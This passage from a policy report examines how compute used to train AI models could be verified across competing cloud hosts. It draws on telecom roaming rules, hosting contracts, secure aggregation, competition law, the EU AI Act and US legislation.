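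Other fields reveal the state of the developer's business. The number of chips used for serving rises and falls with customer demand, and a forecast that it will double in October suggests a launch that month. In the example, 16,000 of the 120,000 reserved chip-hours had no job running. A host that knows its customer has bought too much capacity can bargain harder over the next contract.

The host already knows much of this about its own site. A compute declaration would add the purpose of each job, the code that links the parts of a run, and the work done at other hosts. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic has built software that assigns jobs to different kinds of chips at different cloud companies. Each host therefore sees only part of Anthropic's work, and a record of its work at all hosts would reveal far more than any one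 host's bill.

Some totals are already public. Forlini reports that computing cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for 2.8 billion chip-hours, or about 1.3 million chips running all quarter. The estimate is crude because prices vary by chip and contract. It also doesn't show how much of the computing was for training or when any run took place, which are the details most worth protecting.

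### Hosts that build their own models

SpaceX rents chips to a competitor in a data centre where it also trains its own model. In its prospectus, as quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), SpaceX says that it is training Grok 5 at COLOSSUS II and that Anthropic is renting capacity there and at the older COLOSSUS site. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, a total of nearly $45 billion according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Further deals had raised the possible total to $120.5 billion by October.

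Google, another of Anthropic's hosts and rivals, also rents from SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* points out that Google owns SpaceX shares and that one of its executives has sat on SpaceX's board since 2015. None of this means that Google has seen Anthropic's usage data, but a verifier that wanted to keep one host's records from another would have to consider who owns and directs each host.

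| Host | Developers that rent from it | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Anthropic, Google | Trains Grok |
| Google | Anthropic | Sells its own models |
| Amazon | Anthropic | Sells its own models |
| Microsoft | Anthropic, OpenAI | Sells its own models |
| CoreWeave | OpenAI, Meta | Its customers compete with each other |

Anthropic describes its relationship with Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "multifaceted and complex", since all three supply it, invest in it, buy from it and compete with it. It warns investors that the three companies could put their own computing needs first, and that they may "gain insight" into its requirements and use this to compete with it. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't evidence that any host has done this. But it does show that a developer's concern about its records would not just be an excuse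 to avoid verification.

A developer's list of hosts can be sensitive. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' securities filings and counted 18 relationships with suppliers, investors and hosts. Both sides named the relationship in only four cases. Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, but its prospectus did not mention Akamai. A verifier therefore can't rely on public filings to check whether a developer has declared all its hosts.

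A developer can keep its records from rivals by leaving their data centres. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, other companies will find the sites and power and manage the buildings. Anthropic will lease the capacity from them, paying $125.2 billion in rent over five years. This should reduce how much its rivals learn, but a verifier may also lose access to the host's detailed usage records. The companies managing the buildings would probably still have electricity readings, so the verifier should ask them for those.

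### What a hosting contract promises

The published, partly redacted *Master Services Agreement* between OpenAI and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, shows what protection a large developer can negotiate. CoreWeave may not access or use anything OpenAI stores or creates on the machines unless the law requires it. It may share OpenAI's confidential information only with staff and contractors who need it to carry out the agreement. The existence of the agreement also counts as confidential.

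These terms matter even though CoreWeave is mainly a host, because it also has a contract with Meta, one of OpenAI's competitors. If either company could see the other's records, the harm would be much the same as if the host built models itself. OpenAI also rents from Microsoft and Oracle, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, says in a statement published by CoreWeave.

The contract also limits what CoreWeave may measure. It can collect statistics about its own performance, such as error rates and capacity utilisation, as long as they couldn't be used to discover OpenAI's confidential information. This probably allows a count of chips and active hours, but not the second-by-second readings that Rahman and Tajdari used to detect training, because their purpose is to reveal what the customer is doing. If OpenAI's job log is on the rented machines, CoreWeave may not open it, so a verifier would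 have to get it from OpenAI.

CoreWeave could disclose confidential information if the law required it, as operators can under roaming agreements. It would have to try to warn OpenAI, disclose only what the law required and seek confidential treatment for what it disclosed.

A host with its own model team would need stricter terms. A need-to-know rule should already keep that team away from a customer's records, but the customer can't see whether the host enforces it. The host could keep usage records in a system the model team can't access, log every time someone opened a file, and let an outside auditor inspect the log. The auditor would also have to check managers who oversee both businesses, since they could pass on what they learned without sending anyone a file.

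An access log that the host could not alter would also protect an honest host. If the host launched a product like its customer's soon after receiving the customer's forecast, the log could help show that its model team had not seen the forecast.

### Where roaming partners compete

Spanish and Canadian networks rarely compete for the same customers. If a Canadian network learns how many Spanish visitors used their phones in July, it can do little with that to win business in Spain. The main exceptions are competing networks that belong to international groups, and roaming arrangements within a single country.

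Under national roaming, customers of one network use another network in the same country. This helps a new operator that hasn't finished building its own network. When Free Mobile launched in France in 2012, its customers could use Orange's network where Free had no coverage. While they did, Orange could see where its competitor's customers were and how much they used their phones.

Virtual operators depend even more on a competitor. They sell mobile service under their own name but own no radio network, so they rent capacity from a company that usually competes for the same customers. BEREC (2025), the body of European telecoms regulators, found that many virtual operators cannot negotiate wholesale roaming prices below the legal maximum. Most buy roaming through their host network and pay it a significant mark-up. Network owners earned annual gross margins of about 23–36% on resold roaming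 calls between 2019 and 2024.

The virtual operator is the closest counterpart in telecoms to a developer that rents chips from a rival. The main difference is that virtual operators are generally small and have little bargaining power, while a developer that pays $1.25 billion a month can demand better terms. A smaller AI company may be much more like a virtual operator.

### Applying the European rules to hosts

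The EU's Roaming Regulation requires network owners to meet all reasonable requests for wholesale roaming access. BEREC (2026) explained in its June guidelines how national regulators should apply this requirement. The guidelines are not an official legal interpretation, but regulators must take the utmost account of them and are expected to give objective reasons if they depart from them.

A network operator may refuse access only for objectively justified reasons, such as technical impossibility or a threat to the network's integrity. It cannot refuse because the applicant is a competitor, has few customers or could get access from another operator. It must explain any refusal in writing, and BEREC thinks it should do so within about a month.

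An equivalent rule for hosts would prevent a cloud company from turning away a developer because the two sell rival models. BEREC does not accept a saturated network as a reason to refuse roaming, but that position would be harder to apply to hosts. Phones share a network's capacity, so one more visitor makes little difference, while a host usually reserves chips for one customer at a time. If all 20,000 chips at a site are in use, the host can't supply another 5,000 without taking them from someone. A fairer rule would let a full host refuse new customers, but require it to show how it had divided the chips between its customers and its own model team.

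BEREC already has a tool that could help with this. Apart from price, a network must give other operators terms equivalent to those it gives itself, including on delivery and repair times. It should also report the quality of service for the operator in question, for all such operators together, and for its own business. A host could publish the same three figures for chip deliveries and repairs. But with only two outside customers, each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. A developer with 60 of the 90 repairs would know that the other customer had 30.

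#### Asking for less information

Networks may ask an applicant only for the information they need to provide access. Before signing, the applicant should not have to reveal commercially sensitive details of its planned service. The network can check that the service is for people who travel periodically and ask for forecasts to plan capacity. BEREC opposes penalties such as worse service for a missed forecast, so Wind Hellas' old rule, which removed service guarantees when traffic differed from the forecast by 10%, would be hard to defend today.

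A host similarly needs to know how many chips a developer wants, when, and how they should be linked, but not that they are for the developer's next model. The developer could send the run code and purpose to the verifier without showing them to the host.

This would protect the most sensitive fields without making the totals less accurate. But the host could no longer do the check Heim and colleagues proposed, which compares the stated purpose with the host's own readings. The verifier would have to do it instead, using either the host's readings or its own sensors.

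#### Reporting only totals

Networks may take measures against permanent roaming if they can show that a significant share of another operator's customers roam permanently. The evidence can include total roaming traffic but should not include individual customers' traffic details. For connected machines, BEREC suggests that the share of SIMs could be a suitable indicator.

Totals protect a developer much less than they protect travellers, because each traveller contributes very little to the total, while a single training run can make up most of it. In the earlier daily record, one run accounted for 91,200 of the 98,000 active chip-hours, or 93%. A rival that saw only the total could still estimate the run's size fairly well, and would notice the day it stopped.

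The verifier would also lose information it needs. In roaming, a network can act on a pattern across many customers, but the thresholds for AI models require the verifier to examine individual runs. The rule therefore makes sense only for information that other companies might see.

#### Asking before cutting off a customer

A network cannot end a roaming agreement because of permanent roaming without its national regulator's permission. BEREC expects it to try milder measures first, such as raising charges within the legal maximum or getting the other operator to promise to enforce its fair-use policy. If these fail, the network can apply to the regulator, which consults its counterpart in the other operator's country and must decide within three months.

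The terms for suspending or ending service in AI contracts vary widely. CoreWeave may suspend OpenAI's service only in a few situations, such as planned maintenance, an event outside its control, or a legally binding demand from a regulator. SpaceX and Anthropic can each end their agreement on 90 days' notice. Google's contract with SpaceX has the same notice period, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

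A host's right to end a contract at short notice also affects verification. Suppose a developer's log shows 10% fewer chip-hours than the host's record. If the developer needs those chips for its next model and the host can end the contract on 90 days' notice, the developer may not complain. The verifier would then see matching records because the developer was afraid to contradict the host. Honest disagreement would be safer if a host that competes with its customer needed a regulator's permission to end the contract.

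Three months is too long to wait if the customer is hiding a dangerous training run. BEREC's procedure leaves networks free to act against fraud, and regulators can order that a breach of the regulation stop immediately. Hosting would need a similar exception. The host could report its suspicion to the regulator, but because it competes with the customer, it could suspend service only if the regulator ordered it to. CoreWeave's contract already allows suspension on a regulator's order.

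### Keeping the figures secret

The rules above limit what a host can ask for and do, but they don't provide a way to add up records from several hosts without showing each host what the others sold. A clearing house could do this, and its totals would be as accurate as the records it received. But it would know every large developer's schedule, so a leak or a dishonest employee there could do more damage than a leak at any one host. Competing hosts should not own it or choose its staff.

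Rounding makes each record less revealing, but it can also hide that a developer has crossed a threshold. The three hosts in the earlier example each supplied 2.4 million H100-hours, which together, at 45% utilisation, put the developer above the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. If each host rounds to the nearest million, the verifier's total is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 million H100-hours, or 9.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Adding first and rounding afterwards gives 7 million, or 1.12 × 10^25. The clearing house should therefore receive exact figures and round only the total it passes on.

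Delaying records protects launch plans without changing the numbers, but the verifier may learn of a problem too late. If records arrived three months after the end of each month, the verifier would first see figures for a run from 1 June to 30 July two months after it ended. One solution is to delay only the details. Each company would send daily fingerprints of its records, along with an alert if its own figures passed a set level, and hand over the full records after the model's launch. The verifier could demand them earlier if it received an alert.

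With encryption, hosts can add up their figures without revealing them even to a clearing house. In a technique called secure aggregation, each pair of hosts agrees on a secret random number. One adds it to its figure and the other subtracts it:

| Host | True figure (millions of chip-hours) | Secret numbers | Figure sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | + 31 + 47 | 80.4 |
| B | 2.4 | − 31 + 12 | −16.6 |
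| C | 2.4 | − 47 − 12 | −56.6 |
| Total | 7.2 | 0 | 7.2 |

The secret numbers cancel out, so the verifier gets the correct total. Real systems use much larger random numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, so the figures sent reveal nothing about the true ones. If a host in the group fails to report, the numbers don't cancel and the total is useless, which makes the omission easy to notice.

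The calculation loses no accuracy, but the verifier can no longer see where an error came from. If the developer declares 7.2 million chip-hours and the hosts' total is 6.2 million, any of the three hosts could have left out the missing million. Each host should therefore also send a fingerprint of its true figure, so that the verifier can ask to see the figure if the totals disagree. The host has to mix a secret random number into the fingerprint, because otherwise someone could try every plausible figure until one matched.

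Encryption has other limits. Hosts A and B could work out C's figure if they saw what C sent, because together they know both of C's secret numbers. The total would leave out any host outside the group. The method also doesn't limit what a host learns from running its own machines. It is most useful for routine checks of whether a developer's combined use is near a threshold, after which the verifier could ask for the underlying records.

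### Sharing data without breaking competition law

Competition law gives hosts and developers another reason to be careful about sharing data. Hosts that knew how much spare capacity their rivals had could more easily keep prices high, and developers that knew one another's training schedules could avoid racing to launch. Authorities may treat such exchanges as part of an illegal agreement, even if the companies began sharing data for safety reasons.

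In 1996 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission set conditions under which they would not normally challenge health care companies for sharing price and cost data through surveys. A third party had to run the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each published statistic had to combine figures from at least five companies, none of which could account for more than 25% of it. Other industries followed the same conditions until the agencies withdrew them in 2023.

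This kind of sharing works badly in a small market under these conditions. A published average for the three hosts in the example would not have met them, because there were too few companies and each supplied a third of the total. The required delay would also have made the figures useless for supervising a run in progress. A verifier can avoid much of this problem by collecting detailed data without sending any of it back to the competitors.

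Competition authorities could reduce the remaining legal risk by publishing guidance on compute records, specifying who may receive which data and how soon.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest an information-sharing platform for cloud companies. If it let each host look up a customer's use at other hosts, it would give competitors information that competition law tries to stop them from sharing. It would be safer for every host to report separately to the verifier, under a legal duty, and to receive in return only questions about its own records.

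## Who could require the records and act on them

Roaming agreements need little outside enforcement because each network can withhold something the other wants. A visited network that sends no valid TAP file doesn't get paid, and a home network that doesn't pay can lose service for its customers abroad. The EU Roaming Regulation controls access and prices, but networks were exchanging billing records long before it existed.

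A developer pays its cloud host whether or not a verifier sees a record. For compute declarations to work like roaming, the host or the developer would have to lose something when a record is missing or false.

### What could take the place of payment

The contract between host and developer could include a modest penalty. For example, the developer could hold back 5% of the price until the verifier accepted the host's records. A host renting out 7.2 million chip-hours at an assumed $2 each would have $720,000 at stake, which should be enough to discourage carelessness. It would not discourage collusion, because a developer that also wanted to hide the use could pay the host the withheld money anyway.

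Governments can withhold chips, which are worth much more. The 5,000 chips in the earlier examples would cost about $150 million, and a host that couldn't buy them would lose up to $240,000 a day in rent. The United States already offers a small version of this bargain. It gives some foreign data centres Data Center Validated End User status, which makes it easier for them to receive controlled chips. In return, they must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, as Avellar and Grunewald note. The logs show where the chips are, but the same condition could also cover records of their use.

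Heim and colleagues discuss applying this to whole countries, so that only those with adequate compute oversight could import the best chips. Similarly, access to the American banking system already depends partly on a country's rules against money laundering. Heim and colleagues warn that the approach carries significant risks. It works only while the United States and its allies control the manufacture of advanced chips, and it affects only future purchases. A host that already had enough chips could stop reporting and keep renting them out for years.

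The third thing a government can withhold is access to customers, which is how the EU reaches developers based elsewhere.

### What developers must declare

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a compute declaration. It applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, with more duties for larger models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that can generate language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations. The developer must document the computing and energy used and give the records on request to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. Some open-source models are exempt.

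A developer must notify the European Commission when its model exceeds 10^25 operations. The Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the official text as amended to July 2026, allows two weeks from the day the model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The notice must include enough information to show that the model has crossed the threshold or will do so. If the developer doesn't give notice, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative.

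The law doesn't say exactly when a developer "knows". Erben and colleagues suggest it is when the developer commits the chips, usually days to two weeks before training. By then it should be able to declare the size of the cluster, the expected utilisation and the shortest and longest likely duration. If a developer reserves 5,000 H100s for 60 days and expects 35% utilisation, it has nothing to declare, because the total would be 9.0 × 10^24, below the threshold. If utilisation turns out to be 45%, the run will cross the threshold on day 52, and the developer could probably predict this within the first weeks.

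A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, a modification that used 9.0 × 10^24 would be just below the limit, at 30%.

American state laws use compute thresholds mainly to decide which developers they cover. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold.

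| Law | Threshold in operations | What the developer must provide | To whom | Host's duty to confirm the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, documentation | 10^23, as a guide | Computing, training time and energy use | AI Office, on request | None |
| EU AI Act, notification | 10^25 | Evidence that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold | European Commission | None |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | 10^26 | Safety plans and reports of serious incidents, but no regular compute total | The public and state authorities | None |

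Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, while SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

The last column of the table is the main weakness. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission demand any information it needs to assess compliance, but only from the developer. A developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can be fined. The Commission could probably use this power to ask for cloud invoices and usage exports, which would give it the host's figures through the developer. The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the Commission appoint independent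 experts to evaluate a model and request access to the model and its source code, but neither would show how many chips trained the model.

Erben and colleagues think asking hosts directly for data would be technically feasible but legally hard, since about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Their fallback is a voluntary scheme in which developers ask hosts for data as proof of compliance, and hosts may refuse. Honest developers might welcome this. Because dishonest ones wouldn't ask for the data, the scheme would help only if the Commission looked more closely at declarations without a host's record.

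### American power over cloud hosts

President Biden's 2023 order put duties on hosts under two older laws. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president control dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. The Defense Production Act lets the government collect information about American industry, and the order used it to require owners of clusters above 10^20 operations per second, with fast links between the machines, to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

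Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. The site with 20,000 chips in the earlier example would have been exempt, although a quarter of its chips could cross the EU threshold in 60 days. Heim and colleagues also point out that the order did not specify how to check what developers reported about their training. They doubt that either law could support permanent oversight, because one depends on a continuing emergency and the other provides no clear way to verify compliance.

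President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The customer-identification rule proposed under it would have made hosts report certain training runs by foreign customers, but AGORA lists the rule as not enacted. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) lists the customer details it covered: name, address, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. The rule also drew on an order from Trump's first term, so both Trump and Biden had supported identifying foreign customers.

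Export controls are the government's other tool, but they generally apply when a chip crosses a border, not when someone abroad rents it. The Remote Access Security Act would change this. An earlier version did not pass the Senate. The House of Representatives passed the new bill by 369 votes to 22, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported at the end of July that the Senate had not yet voted on it.

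The bill would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control agency in the Commerce Department, regulate a foreign person's use of controlled chips over a network. BIS would choose the chips, countries and conditions. IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill, argues in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly.

If the bill became law, BIS might require a host to keep usage records as a condition of serving foreign customers. A host that sent no records would then lose those customers, which is fairly close to how roaming works. But the bill covers only foreign persons, so it would not help verify what an American developer did on rented chips in Texas. The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, is weaker still. *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole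 with Cloud Security Act* (2026) describes the act's reports from hosts as voluntary.

Three further proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, would apply to domestic developers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None was law in early December 2026. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could presumably compare a declaration with the job logs if the law gave them access.

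Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, under a voluntary accord that the White House announced in September. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month after the hiring deadline, so the auditors may start before they know what to check against. Google and SpaceX are hosts as well as developers, but the list leaves out other hosts such as Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave. An auditor at Anthropic could therefore see Anthropic's job logs without having any right to inspect Amazon's meters.

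### What the US Constitution may protect

An American law that required compute records could face challenges under two constitutional amendments. Lu concludes in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology that the government could probably demand facts about usage but not the customer's encrypted data. No court has ruled on compute reporting, so Lu argues from similar cases.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) the Supreme Court held that it does not protect the numbers a customer dials, because the customer has already given them to the phone company, which records them for its own business. Lu expects courts to treat chip-hours, usage logs and payment details the same way. The content of a customer's files has a stronger claim to protection, especially if the customer has encrypted them.

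Who decides to search also matters. Courts have accepted that companies must report child abuse images they find, partly because the law does not require them to look. A host that reports what its billing system already records should be in a similar position. If a law required the host to inspect customers' code for signs of dangerous training, a court might treat it as the government's agent, and the inspection would then have to meet the same standard as a police search. Cloud contracts may not solve this, because courts disagree about whether accepting a company's terms amounts to consent.

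The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts are lenient when a required disclosure is factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. A requirement to report that 4,000 chips ran for 24 hours should qualify, but a requirement to give an opinion on whether the resulting model could help hackers might not, since the host would have to judge both the model and the customer's intentions.

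Lu's most contested argument is that forcing a host to build a way around its own encryption would also violate the First Amendment, because the encryption software expresses the company's views on privacy. Courts protect some code as speech, but they distinguish it from code that merely performs a function. The question came up when the FBI tried to make Apple unlock an iPhone in 2016, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the court settled the question.

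The daily record described earlier mostly stays within these limits, because the developer, not the host, would state the purpose. Second-by-second readings used to detect hidden training are less certain to do so, because a host that collected them only for the government would have trouble claiming a business reason. Lu suggests using hardware that reveals only whether a customer complied, but acknowledges that the easiest facts to collect may reveal little about the actual risk.

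### Three possible keepers

Someone has to maintain the codes, receive the records and respond when the records are wrong. The table compares three candidates for this role: an industry association like the GSMA, a group of accredited auditors and a public regulator.

| | Association | Accredited auditors | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Member companies | The audited company, or a levy | Taxpayers, or a levy |
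| What a host could lose | Membership or its code | A clean audit report | Money or a licence, if the law covers hosts |
| Host outside the jurisdiction | Can join voluntarily | Can admit auditors by contract | Pressure through its customers, its chip supply or its own government |

An association would be the quickest way to agree on a format, and it could work across borders from the start. But operators value a GSMA code because they need it to get paid, whereas a host expelled from a compute association would keep its chips and its customers unless a regulator refused to accept declarations that relied on unregistered hosts. Members would also be judging themselves and their competitors, so an association is better suited to writing the rules than to enforcing them.

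Auditors could visit sites, compare records and run test jobs. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit such auditors for export controls, but no such system exists yet. An auditor who approved false records could lose accreditation, and with it all future work of this kind. This risk would give auditors a stronger personal incentive than an association's staff would have. However, if the host chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor also has a reason not to upset the host.

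A levy on chip-hours would remove much of this conflict if the regulator assigned the auditors itself and paid them from the levy. A rate of four cents per chip-hour, or 2% of the assumed price, would raise $288,000 from a run of 7.2 million chip-hours. That would almost cover the $290,000 cost of repeating 29 sampled hours of the run. Smaller customers could pay a lower rate, since most would never come near a threshold.

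Only a regulator can compel a company that doesn't want to take part. Heim and colleagues suggest licensing hosts, requiring companies to report sales of advanced chips, and making spot checks. They want extra scrutiny where a host and developer are the same company or close partners. But regulators have limited staff. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald expect the agency to remain short of resources even if it gets the money, so they favour checks that private companies can carry out under the agency's supervision.

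The most workable arrangement is probably for an association to maintain the format and codes, auditors to check the records, and a regulator to assign the auditors and impose the penalties. The regulator would need legal power over hosts, which the AI Act does not give the Commission.

American export law still applies to chips after they reach hosts abroad, so BIS can impose civil penalties on a foreign company that resells them illegally. Avellar and Grunewald warn, however, that tracing the chips through foreign companies may be impractical without help from other governments. A European regulator could instead require any developer that wanted to sell its model in the EU to obtain a signed record from every host it had used, in any country, or accept the highest plausible estimate of its compute.

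Two governments may also give hosts conflicting orders. Europe's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, and Heim and colleagues expect similar trouble if the US government demands reports on European customers. They suggest that American hosts report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, which would then share some of the information.

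For wider coordination, they look to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. Most countries want to stop terrorists and criminals from moving money, whereas some may see light AI rules as a way to attract data centres. A host in such a country could still serve developers with no European customers, as long as it didn't need new American chips.
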